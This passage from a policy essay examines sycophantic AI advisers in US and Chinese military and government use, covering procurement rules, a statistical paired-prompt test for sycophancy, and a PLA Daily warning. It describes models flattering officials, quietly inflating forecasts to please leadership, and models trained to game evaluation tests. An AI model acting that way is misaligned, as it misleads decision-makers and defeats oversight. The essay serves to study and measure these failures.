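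Documents could show whether the change was deliberate. The strongest evidence that it was would be a supplier's instructions to mark down answers that challenge an official, or an agency's complaint that an accurate assessment was unhelpful. If agencies complain only about refusals, and paired-prompt results stay the same after suppliers remove those refusals, the critics are wrong. Removing refusals could increase dissent, because when Claude declined to assess a threat, it gave officials no assessment that could contradict theirs.

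No such comparison appears to be public, and suppliers could adapt in ways that make one harder. The law firm Holland & Knight told contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the Pentagon's new standards might require "a bifurcated product strategy", which in practice could mean one product for the military and another for everyone else. Any sycophancy added to the military product would then stay out of the public one, but outside auditors would not find it because they mostly test public products.

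Suppliers also differ in how easily an agency can replace them, and an agency will tolerate a difficult one if it can't get the same capability elsewhere. Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber abilities, and that the memorandum's exceptions allow this. Such dependence on one supplier is becoming less common for ordinary advice. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Having several suppliers gives a commander more chances of hearing a dissenting answer, but it also makes each supplier easier to replace.

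### Updates and repairs

The memorandum's rule on modifications could protect an official from an update that makes an AI adviser more flattering, but it could also keep such an update in place for longer. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, a promise not to interfere may not be enough, and the agency may need its own copy of the model that the supplier can't access.

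The memorandum does not define "materially", the word that determines how many updates need approval. The White House fact sheet omits it and refers only to "prior approval". Under that wording, a supplier would need permission to change even one line of its system prompt, which the Grok episodes suggest can matter.

The rule would have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI released its flattering ChatGPT update without announcing it. An agency with the right to approve updates could have tested this one with paired prompts before its staff received it. But OpenAI fixed the fault within days. If each step of the fix had needed approval, officials might have kept using the flattering version for weeks.

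Which effect is larger depends on how good the agency's tests are. Suppose a supplier issues a flattering update and takes *d* days to notice and repair it. Under the rule, the agency tests the update first and catches the fault with probability *p*. If it misses the fault, officials use the flattering version for *d* days plus the *a* days that the agency takes to approve the repair. The expected exposure is (1 − *p*)(*d* + *a*) days, compared with *d* days without the rule, so the rule helps only if

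*p* > *a* / (*d* + *a*)

If the supplier repairs a fault in three days, as in the ChatGPT case, and approval takes 30 days, the agency would have to catch 91 per cent of such faults. If the supplier needs 60 days to notice and repair the fault, the agency needs to catch only a third. The rule therefore suits a classified system with few users, where faults can go unnoticed for months, better than a public chatbot. An agency that doesn't test for sycophancy will catch almost none of these faults (*p* is about zero), so for them the rule only adds a delay.

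A contract could remove most of that delay by approving some repairs in advance. The supplier could then immediately return to a version the agency had already tested, and notify the agency the same day. A new version would still need testing. Hegseth's memo leaves limited time for this, because it makes the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying them. An agency under that deadline might approve updates without testing them properly.

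The rule also restrains only companies and adversaries, so an agency could block its supplier's access to the model and still let an aide rewrite the office's prompt daily.

### The overdue governance policy

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems. The policy does not appear to have been published by late November. It may exist in restricted form, since a classified annex to the memorandum was due on the same date. Either way, it is not publicly known whether agencies must test advisers for sycophancy, record their forecasts or keep copies of the instructions that staff write. The memorandum separately orders standard test methods, which go to the White House for review.

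The closest public text is a Department of Homeland Security directive, revised in September, that covers AI in the department's national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, it requires human oversight when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects areas such as civil rights, safety or strategic assets. The department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including a prohibition. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers have no expiry date and need no independent review. By contrast, the exceptions in Trump's memorandum expire after a year.

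The directive takes its definition of high-impact AI from OMB guidance for civilian agencies, and Trump told the drafters of the missing policy to stay as consistent with that guidance as they appropriately could. The policy may therefore use the same test, which is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. That test would fit an AI adviser badly, because a minister who read the assistant's forecast alongside three other papers could say that it was not a principal basis for the blockade. Even if the test applied, the minister herself might satisfy a requirement for human oversight, and she is the person least likely to notice that the assistant agrees with her too readily.

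## The US rule that AI bought by agencies be truth-seeking

The rule for most language models that US agencies buy for ordinary work comes closer to banning sycophancy than the requirements for national security AI do. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, lets agencies buy only models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025).

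The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires the model to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

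An assistant whose forecast changes with the minister's preference violates the truth-seeking principle, because the evidence is the same either way. But none of an agency's instructions under the order requires it to test for this, so it could follow them all and never find out.

### What agencies must ask suppliers

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies must apply the order. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the memo, known as M-26-04, on 11 December. Agencies must write the two principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model and, where practical, into existing contracts before extending them. They must request four things from a supplier, and can request more if the planned use requires it. The last column below is an assessment of how much each item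 could reveal about an agreeable adviser.

| Item | When agencies request it | What it could reveal about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Nothing, since it covers permitted uses |
| Model, system or data card | Always | A sycophancy score, if the developer chose to publish one |
| User guides | Always | Perhaps advice on neutral wording |
| Channel for user feedback | Always | Only what users notice and report |
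| System prompts and training methods | If needed | Instructions that encourage agreement |
| Results of bias tests | If needed | Whether the model treats political parties alike, but not whether it treats users alike |
| Controls such as customizable instructions | If needed | What the agency's own staff can change |
| Changes made by a reseller or integrator | If needed | Instructions added after the developer's own tests |

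Vought told agencies to make these requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a supplier that refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, a supplier that has not fixed the problem within a reasonable time must also pay the cost of removing its model.

An agency could give suppliers credit for low sycophancy without waiting for a new rule. In a footnote, Vought allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided that the solicitation includes the relevant criteria.

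Vought's memo exempts national security systems, which Trump's June 2026 memorandum covers. An assistant that helps plan a blockade would probably be exempt, while one that advises on farm subsidies would not. Vought still encouraged agencies to apply his requirements to exempt systems where practicable. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy truth-seeking models after that, but without detailed instructions.

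### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter of 8 May, sets out procedures for carrying out Vought's instructions. The office that wants an AI system must first assess the system's likely impact and what bias testing it needs. The solicitation must then set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, and the system must pass validation tests before anyone uses it.

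A standard contract clause that comes with the letter requires the contractor to test periodically for ideological, demographic or viewpoint bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. The contractor must give written notice before making material changes reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the answers. If the contractor fails to correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend some of the system's functions or end the contract.

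These tools are much stronger than a general promise to be truthful, but the contractor runs most of the clause's tests itself and gives the government a summary on request. The contractor also warrants only that it used reasonable processes to promote factual answers, not that a given share of the answers will be right. The accuracy threshold in the solicitation could fill that gap, but only if the office sets one for forecasts as well as for facts that are easy to check.

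The letter also leaves out the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories. The department has promised separate guidance for them because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

### Why a neutral model can still flatter

A prompt-pair test for political bias usually changes the subject of the question. The tester might ask the AI to assess a Democratic tax plan and then a similar Republican one, and compare the answers. To find sycophancy, the tester has to keep the plan the same and change the opinion of it that the user expresses.

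A model can pass the political test by telling each user what they want to hear. Suppose it praises a tax cut to supporters and criticizes the cut to opponents. If the two groups are the same size, the model's answers are balanced on average, but none of the users has received candid advice.

The exception for judgements "prompted by" the user could help a supplier defend such a model. Its obvious purpose is to let an official ask for a speech written from a conservative or a progressive standpoint. But the order does not define "prompted by", and a supplier could argue that a user who states an opinion has prompted the answer that agrees with it. That argument should fail for a forecast, because the exception is part of the neutrality principle and the truth-seeking principle has no such exception. The Energy Department's clause is also narrower than the order's exception. It requires neutral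 answers "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", and a minister who mentions that she favours a blockade has not explicitly requested an answer from that perspective.

The feedback channel is even less likely to catch sycophancy, because users have little reason to report an answer they like. Suppose an adviser wrongly agrees with the minister 20 times and rightly contradicts her 20 times. If she reports a fifth of the answers that contradict her and none of those that agree, the supplier receives four complaints, all about correct answers. If the supplier responds by making the model disagree less, the model's advice will get worse.

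### Who decides what is neutral

Supporters of the order can point out that it governs only what the government buys. In it, Trump accepts that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against ideologies that developers promote at the expense of accuracy. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. An official given a false answer because a developer wanted a particular social outcome has much the same complaint as one given a flattering answer, so a rule against the first kind of answer could reasonably cover the second.

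The order is less even-handed about which ideologies count as dogma. The only one it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Vought's memo restates the neutrality principle without the DEI example, so its wording is more balanced.

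Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the administration treats its own worldview as neutral and regards efforts to reduce discriminatory results as departures from the truth. David Sacks, who helped lead the administration's AI policy, called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling" in a post that Smith quotes. They disagree about whether correcting for unequal outcomes makes a model more or less accurate, and the order's definition of truth-seeking doesn't settle that.

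Some critics doubt that anyone could write a neutral standard. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* cites a Stanford paper that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that technical efforts to contain perceived bias had not yet worked, and that foreign customers would not want models shaped by the US government's whims. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, an agency can still find that one model is much less biased than another.

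The greater danger with an AI adviser is that the people whose policy it criticizes may also judge whether its answer is biased. If an assistant warns a minister that her sanctions will mostly hurt the poor, she could report the warning as ideological. The supplier could defend the warning as truthful, but it can't prove a forecast when the complaint is made, and softening the answer may be cheaper than a dispute.

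Pentagon contracts now include a procedure for such complaints. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that new guidance, which applies the order and Vought's memo, gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation. Parts of the department may adapt the standard wording to the purchase. Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and deter smaller contractors. A large developer can probably afford to contest a notice it considers unfair, but an integrator with one government customer may not want to.

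### The Pentagon's objectivity benchmarks

In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth went beyond documents and complaints by giving the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the deadline unrealistic. In the institute's *Tech leader*, he agrees that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asks what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

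The Pentagon does not appear to have published any such benchmarks by late November. In March, it was still looking for software to run such tests. As Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system that could test any developer's model against the government's criteria. They also wanted to know whether people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. Proposals were due on 24 March, 16 days before Hegseth's deadline. The request covered military tasks in general, so the AI office could have been writing objectivity benchmarks separately. It could also have finished them and kept them secret.

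The guidance on unbiased AI came later, on 20 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Judging by MeriTalk's account, the guidance relies on suppliers' documents, contract wording and complaints rather than a benchmark.

Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release is also a primary criterion, and it sets no minimum time for testing. In the Department of War memo, he listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

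There is a good argument for faster updates, because delays can leave officials with a more sycophantic model. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* notes that Microsoft took 18 months to make an earlier ChatGPT model available on the government's secure cloud. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But agencies would still need to test each new model, because the flattering update of April 2025 was also the latest version when OpenAI released it.

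The Pentagon also has few people to do this work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that in February the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring.

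### A limit on sycophancy that an agency could test

A paired-prompt test avoids much of Dalton's difficulty, because the tester doesn't need to know the objective answer. An agency could therefore write a limit on sycophancy into a contract.

Suppose it prepares 200 scenarios, each with a choice between two defensible options, A and B. Suppose the model then recommends A in 78 per cent of scenarios when the official says she favours A, and in 41 per cent when she says she favours B. The difference, 37 percentage points, is the swing.

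If the tester had used one set of 200 scenarios for officials who favour A and a different set of 200 for those who favour B, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22/200 + 0.41 × 0.59/200) = 0.089

The true swing would probably lie within about 9 points of 37. That is precise enough to show that the model is sycophantic, but not to enforce a 5-point limit. A model with a measured swing of 4 points could be well under or well over the limit.

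More scenarios would help, but the tester would need many. Suppose a much better model has a true swing of 2 points and recommends A about 60 per cent of the time. To measure its swing to within 3 points, the tester would need about 2,050 scenarios in each set.

Pairing reduces this number sharply. Some scenarios favour A strongly and others favour B, but that no longer adds noise if the tester uses the same set for both preferences and compares each scenario with itself. The results for the original 200 scenarios might look like this:

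| Model's recommendations | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| A both times | 76 |
| B both times | 38 |
| The official's choice both times | 80 |
| The opposite of the official's choice both times | 6 |

The swing is still (80 − 6)/200, or 37 points. With *f* scenarios in which the model follows the official, *o* in which it opposes her and *n* in total, the margin of error is now:

1.96 × √(*f* + *o* − (*f* − *o*)²/*n*) / *n* = 0.075

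Pairing has reduced the margin only from 8.9 to 7.5 points because so many of this model's answers change. It helps much more when few answers change, which is the case that matters for a 5-point limit. If the better model follows the official in 4 per cent of scenarios and opposes her in 2 per cent, about 250 paired scenarios can measure its swing to within 3 points. Without pairing, that would take two sets of 2,050.

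The agency should still use more than 250 scenarios. Suppose it requires the top of the 95 per cent range, the measured swing plus the margin of error, to be no higher than 5 points. With 250 scenarios, a model with a true swing of 2 points would fail about half the time, because its measured swing would come out above 2 about half the time. With about 520, it would pass four times in five. The scenarios also need to differ from one another, since 520 versions of one blockade would mostly measure how the model handles that blockade.

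A model can have a low swing and still give bad advice. One that always recommends A has a swing of zero, so the contract also needs a minimum score on past cases with known outcomes. Another model might move towards the official's view in 15 per cent of scenarios and away from it in another 15 per cent, which also gives a swing of zero. The agency should therefore limit the total share of recommendations that change, after running identical prompts repeatedly to measure how often they change by chance. It should report refusals separately, or a supplier could lower the swing by having the model decline the hardest questions.

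Asking for probabilities would make the test more sensitive, because the minister's preference may move a forecast from 55 to 70 per cent without changing the recommendation. The test would also need fewer scenarios. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, 200 pairs are enough to measure the average shift to within 1.4 points. The agency should also look at the largest shifts, because a small average can hide a few very bad answers.

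### Telling deference from a response to evidence

A model that never changed its answer would pass a careless version of this test, but it would be a bad adviser to a minister who has just read a new intelligence report. The tester can separate the effect of her preference from the effect of her evidence by varying them independently. The percentages here are a model's invented forecasts that the adversary will withdraw:

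| What the official tells the model | She opposes the blockade | She favours the blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Only her preference | 40% | 55% |
| Her preference and a report that the adversary is short of fuel | 60% | 75% |

The fuel report raises the forecast by 20 points whichever option she favours, which may be entirely justified. Her preference raises it by 15 points whether or not she supplies the report. The contract should limit only the effect of her preference.

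The tester's prompt should state what the minister prefers rather than what she believes, and should tell the model that she has seen only the file the model has been given. If she says "I expect the adversary to back down", she might know something, and Prendergast's honest analyst would give her opinion some weight for that reason. "I favour a blockade" is much weaker evidence about the adversary.

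A third version of the prompt could give something that sounds like a reason but contains no evidence, such as "because I have thought about this for a long time". If that moves the forecast nearly as far as the fuel report does, the model is responding to the form of an argument rather than its content. The tester should also try evidence against the official's preference. If a minister who favours the blockade and one who opposes it start from the same forecast, a report that the adversary can resupply by air should lower the forecast by about the same amount for both.

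### Suppliers that train for the test

Once payment depends on a test, suppliers have a reason to train their models to pass it. A model could learn to ignore sentences that begin "I favour" and still adjust its answers to a minister's tone, or to a speech in her stored documents. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the Pentagon asked in March for benchmarks that resist gaming and can change as models do.

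A draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for many agencies, would make tests of AI systems harder to game by keeping the methods secret. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), the March draft would let the government test a system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without disclosing how. The government could suspend the system or end the contract if the supplier failed to meet the unbiased AI principles.

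Complete secrecy would give officials too much power, because a supplier can't challenge a failing result without knowing how they obtained it. An agency could publish its method and some practice scenarios, and keep the other scenarios secret. If a model has a swing of 2 points on the practice scenarios and 14 on otherwise similar secret ones, the supplier has probably tuned it to the practice set. The agency could let an independent tester see the secret scenarios and review any result the supplier disputes.

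If the agency runs secret scenarios on the supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to read them. The agency therefore needs either a copy of the model that the supplier cannot monitor or a supply of new scenarios.

The Pentagon's 30-day target is hard to meet because new scenarios take time to write. A test with 520 scenarios, two preferences and five runs of each prompt requires 5,200 answers, which software can collect in hours or days. But if each scenario takes an hour to write, three full-time employees would need more than four weeks, about the whole 30 days. To meet the target, an agency would have to write the scenarios before the model comes out.

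GSA has since revised its draft. The March version required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June version requires them to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft also requires written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination, and caps what a contractor pays for the removal of its system. The clause was still a proposal in August. A strict duty is fairer with a published limit, such as 5 points, because without one a contractor has to guess what it must ensure.

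### Settings that change after the purchase

Under the Energy Department's annual check, a sycophantic update could stay in use for most of a year unless the contractor classed it as a material change and gave notice. An agency could instead rerun the paired prompts whenever the supplier changes the model or its standing instructions, and also once a month in case the supplier doesn't report a change.

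The agency's own staff can also undo a good result by changing the model's instructions, as Grok's instructions and the choices open to an aide suggest. Vought's memo treats customizable instructions as a useful control, and Energy's clause requires the contractor to report its own changes but not those made by the department's staff. If the supplier's model has a swing of 3 points with the settings it delivered, and 18 points after an aide adds "support the minister's priorities", the supplier should not lose payment for the extra 15 points.

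The contract could therefore define a reference configuration that the supplier is responsible for, and the agency could test each office's version separately. Energy's clause already requires features that let the government log and audit the system's use. If the agency also logged every change to an office's instructions, it could rerun the test after each change and remove any instruction that pushed the swing above the limit.

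## The Chinese military's warning about AI that flatters commanders

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), proposed that military AI should pass sycophancy tests before use. The US procurement rules require no such test. According to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the PLA Daily article called sycophancy a "severe threat" that does far more damage in military use than in daily life.

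The article blamed sycophancy on training methods and human feedback, much as OpenAI did after its flattering ChatGPT update. It argued that a sycophantic system reinforces users' prejudices, encloses users in "information cocoons" and supports choices they have already made while ignoring the alternatives. As the PLA adopts generative AI for command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, this would make miscalculations, losses and collateral damage more likely. AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento* reports another of the article's concerns, that people would check the system's output less and become worse at finding its mistakes.

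The danger is least obvious in wargaming. Suppose staff officers believe an enemy will defend the beaches, and they ask a model to play that enemy. A sycophantic model may defend the beaches because the officers expect it to, and their plan then wins. They now have what looks like a test of the plan, rather than just a flattering opinion of it.

AGC Communication News also lists remedies. Before deployment, models would be trained against sycophancy and tested on whether they keep to the facts under pressure. A tester might insist that a correct answer is wrong and count how often the model agrees. Systems that support command decisions or intelligence assessments would have to present their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions, alternative scenarios, the risks, and evidence that others can verify. Cross-checks between several models, wargames against an opponent, and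 human oversight would become standard procedure.

The requirement to present contrary evidence is probably the most useful of these, because a commander can see when that part of an answer is empty. A system could still fill it with weak objections. A wargame is a good way to find strong objections if people play the enemy and want to win.

### The standing of a PLA Daily article

PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and which commands the armed forces. It publishes nothing without institutional authorization, according to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. The article is therefore evidence of a concern that the military is willing to state publicly. It is still commentary, so it doesn't oblige a supplier to change a model or an officer to reject one. The newspaper also prints more speculative pieces,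 such as Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which is about artificial general intelligence, a technology that does not yet exist.

A ministry statement carries more official weight. Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* reproduces remarks that defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin made on 11 March 2026. He said that people must stay in charge of military AI and warned against letting it influence war decisions too much. He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI, so he was also criticizing Washington. A sycophantic adviser could comply with his principle, because the commander would still make the decision, but based on bad advice.

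Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for wording on AI, command and party control. Articles asserting that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects growing coverage of AI, since such articles rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of all those mentioning AI or unmanned systems. The newspaper has long repeated this position on the commander's authority, whereas the warning about sycophancy concerns the quality of the advice that reaches the commander.

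### Accuracy and political obedience in the same model

Chinese developers already have to make their models both accurate and politically acceptable. China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their models generate. The same article of the measures requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that incites people to subvert state power. The measures exempt organizations that don't offer a service to the public, which seems to include the users of a closed military system.

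The regulator came closer to addressing flattery in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft barred providers from leading users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps. Some flattery would fall under that ban. But the draft covered services that offer the public emotional interaction, such as AI companions, so it would not have applied to an AI assistant on a commander's staff.

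Political restrictions can still reach the commander through the model itself. Colville reports in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* that Alibaba's models broadly lean towards "positive messaging" about China for foreign audiences. A military developer who builds on a commercial Chinese model probably also gets its political training, unless someone decides to remove it.

The two duties seldom conflict in training. Raters can reward a model for telling a commander that a bridge won't carry his tanks and mark it down for questioning the party's control of the army. The model then learns to contradict him on practical matters and to repeat the official position on the party. The duties conflict when a military fact implies that the leadership has made a mistake.

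Suppose the commission orders a commander to seize a port and hold it for ten days. His AI adviser estimates an 80 per cent chance of getting the troops across the water, a 70 per cent chance that troops who get across will capture the port intact, and a 60 per cent chance that they will then receive enough supplies for ten days. The adviser can defend each figure against an optimistic commander as a technical estimate. The chance of all three is about 34 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), so the campaign the leadership ordered will probably fail.

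The adviser might refuse to give the overall figure, but then the commander would at least know that something was missing. It would be worse if training had taught it to raise each estimate slightly. Raising all three by about 14 per cent, to 91, 80 and 69 per cent, would bring the overall chance to 50 per cent, and an expert could hardly prove any one of those estimates wrong.

A paired-prompt test that changed only the commander's opinion would miss this bias, because the leadership ordered the campaign in both versions. The tester would have to present the same plan once as the commission's order and once as a classroom exercise. If the forecast chance of success is 50 per cent for the commission's plan and 34 per cent for the exercise, the leadership's backing has raised the forecast. But the tester would then have a written forecast that a campaign the leadership ordered will probably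 fail.

### Who would install a dissenting adviser

Few officers are in a good position to produce such a document. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Five of the six members Xi had appointed in 2022 were then gone, according to Lim. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career disciplinary officer who has never commanded troops in the field, remained. Lim also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent holders, while acting or provisional officers fill nearly half. Officers waiting to be confirmed in their posts have a particular reason to avoid giving offence.

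It is unclear why the two men fell. Some analysts think they clashed with Xi by arguing that the PLA could not learn to fight jointly on a political timetable. Even if that is wrong, officers who believe it will conclude that giving a professional warning about readiness can end a career.

An officer also has little to gain from configuring an adviser to dissent, even if it proves right. If it predicts failure and the campaign succeeds, he looks defeatist. If the campaign fails, his superiors may resent the written warning. If the campaign never takes place, nobody learns whether the forecast was correct, but the warning stays on record. An adviser that predicts success is less risky for him, because he can say that it agreed with everyone else.

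Staff can filter an AI adviser's conclusions just as they filter other information. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes subordinates in China's system selecting intelligence to fit the leadership's views. They can also easily dismiss an unwelcome AI assessment on technical grounds. Colville describes a 2025 journal article in which researchers from the commission's Joint Staff warned of a "trust crisis" because people can't see how AI reaches its decisions. That concern is legitimate, but an officer could choose to raise it only when he dislikes the AI's answer.

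The PLA Daily article may give a braver officer some protection. If he wants his staff's AI adviser to list the evidence against every plan, he can cite the commission's own newspaper. The article would protect him most on ordinary planning questions, such as whether a unit has enough fuel or whether the enemy has moved its air defences. It would protect him much less if the evidence counted against a campaign that Xi had ordered.

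### Why a distrustful leadership might want candour

Xi's distrust of his officers could also make him want an AI adviser that doesn't flatter. Lim cites a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They concluded that the leadership does not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. An adviser that repeated what officers wanted to hear would be useless for that.

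The leadership has shown it worries about false reports. Lim notes that its new disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn units not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results. Xi could also consult an AI adviser in private, where it could contradict him without weakening his authority in front of others. He has more at stake in an accurate forecast than any of his subordinates, since he would be held responsible for a lost war.

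This is a strong argument for candour about the officers, but a weaker one for candour about Xi's own judgement. He might welcome a system that shows a general has exaggerated his brigades' readiness, but reject one that gives his own campaign a one-in-three chance of success. The same system could do the first without the second. The staff who write its instructions would also depend on his favour, so they might make it agree with him even if he had asked for candour.

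PLA Daily has consistently rejected the idea that AI could take over a commander's authority. In Lim's sample, arguments for human command use operational language more than 20 times as often as the language of party control. He cautions that the operational language may also serve a political purpose, because officers who defend the commander's role are defending their own standing. But their objection is to AI making command decisions, so it would not prevent Xi from using AI to check what they tell him.

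Bad data is a more serious obstacle. Suppose ten brigades report being ready for combat, but only six are. A candid model with only those reports will plan for ten. It will give the same wrong answer whatever the commander wants to hear, so it would pass a paired-prompt test. Lim points out that systems relying on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to false reports than systems relying on readiness, logistics or personnel records. Xi's best chance of an independent view may be to compare the brigades' claims with satellite images and fuel records, though someone could falsify the fuel records too.

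PLA Daily discusses parts of this problem openly. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to the quality or management of data. He also found 24 mentions of fabricated data in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. None of the articles he examined connected officers' political reasons for misreporting to the data that military AI would use. He searched by keyword, so he could have missed indirect references. The newspaper's writers may also understand the connection but be unable to print it.

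Other state media have left out awkward facts about Chinese AI. In January 2026, several outlets covered a study in which a small amount of harmful training data made models behave dangerously on unrelated subjects. According to Colville, their articles implied that the researchers had tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but one of the two models was Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA Daily article does acknowledge that sycophancy threatens China's own forces. But it attributes the problem to training and feedback, and so presents it as something engineers can solve without asking why an officer might prefer a flattering answer.

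### What is known about the PLA's systems

Outsiders know little about which language models the PLA uses, and less about their instructions. Haver (2025) judged in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools with proprietary and open-source models, some of them foreign. A foreign model would lack the political training that Chinese rules require, but it could still have learned to flatter from its users' ratings.

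The PLA also has many domestic models to choose from. 王's *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a chapter from a Taiwanese defence institute, cites a count of 1,509 large models from 360 Chinese companies by July 2025. 張's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, in a Taiwanese navy journal, names two AI decision systems in PLA wargaming, 戰顱 (roughly "war skull") and 先知 ("prophet"). We can't tell from the names how either system treats its users' opinions. A system that simulates battles need not be a language model, and may never be given the commander's opinion.

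Published research can also mislead. In January 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from the technology company Baidu. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the newspaper had misread a vague academic paper that described neither a military AI nor an experiment on Baidu's model. Colville also accepts that the Joint Staff researchers' article could be deliberate signalling or misdirection.

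Procurement notices are better evidence because they show what the PLA wants suppliers to deliver. If future notices require tests under pressure or answers that include contrary evidence, officials will have made some of PLA Daily's proposals conditions of purchase. Even then, the notices would probably not show whether an adviser is allowed to predict that a campaign Xi has ordered will fail.

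## Israel's devil's advocate unit and AI set always to dissent

An officer runs less risk in contradicting his leaders' forecast if doing so is his job. Israel gave a few intelligence officers that job after Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973. Military intelligence had ample evidence of the coming attack, but its analysts believed that Egypt would not start a war it could not win, and they explained away each new report. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended a unit to challenge such beliefs.

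The unit belongs to Aman, the military intelligence directorate, which produces Israel's main national assessments. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. The unit is an office that writes papers, unlike the Israeli "tenth man" popularized by a zombie film, who must oppose whatever nine colleagues agree on.

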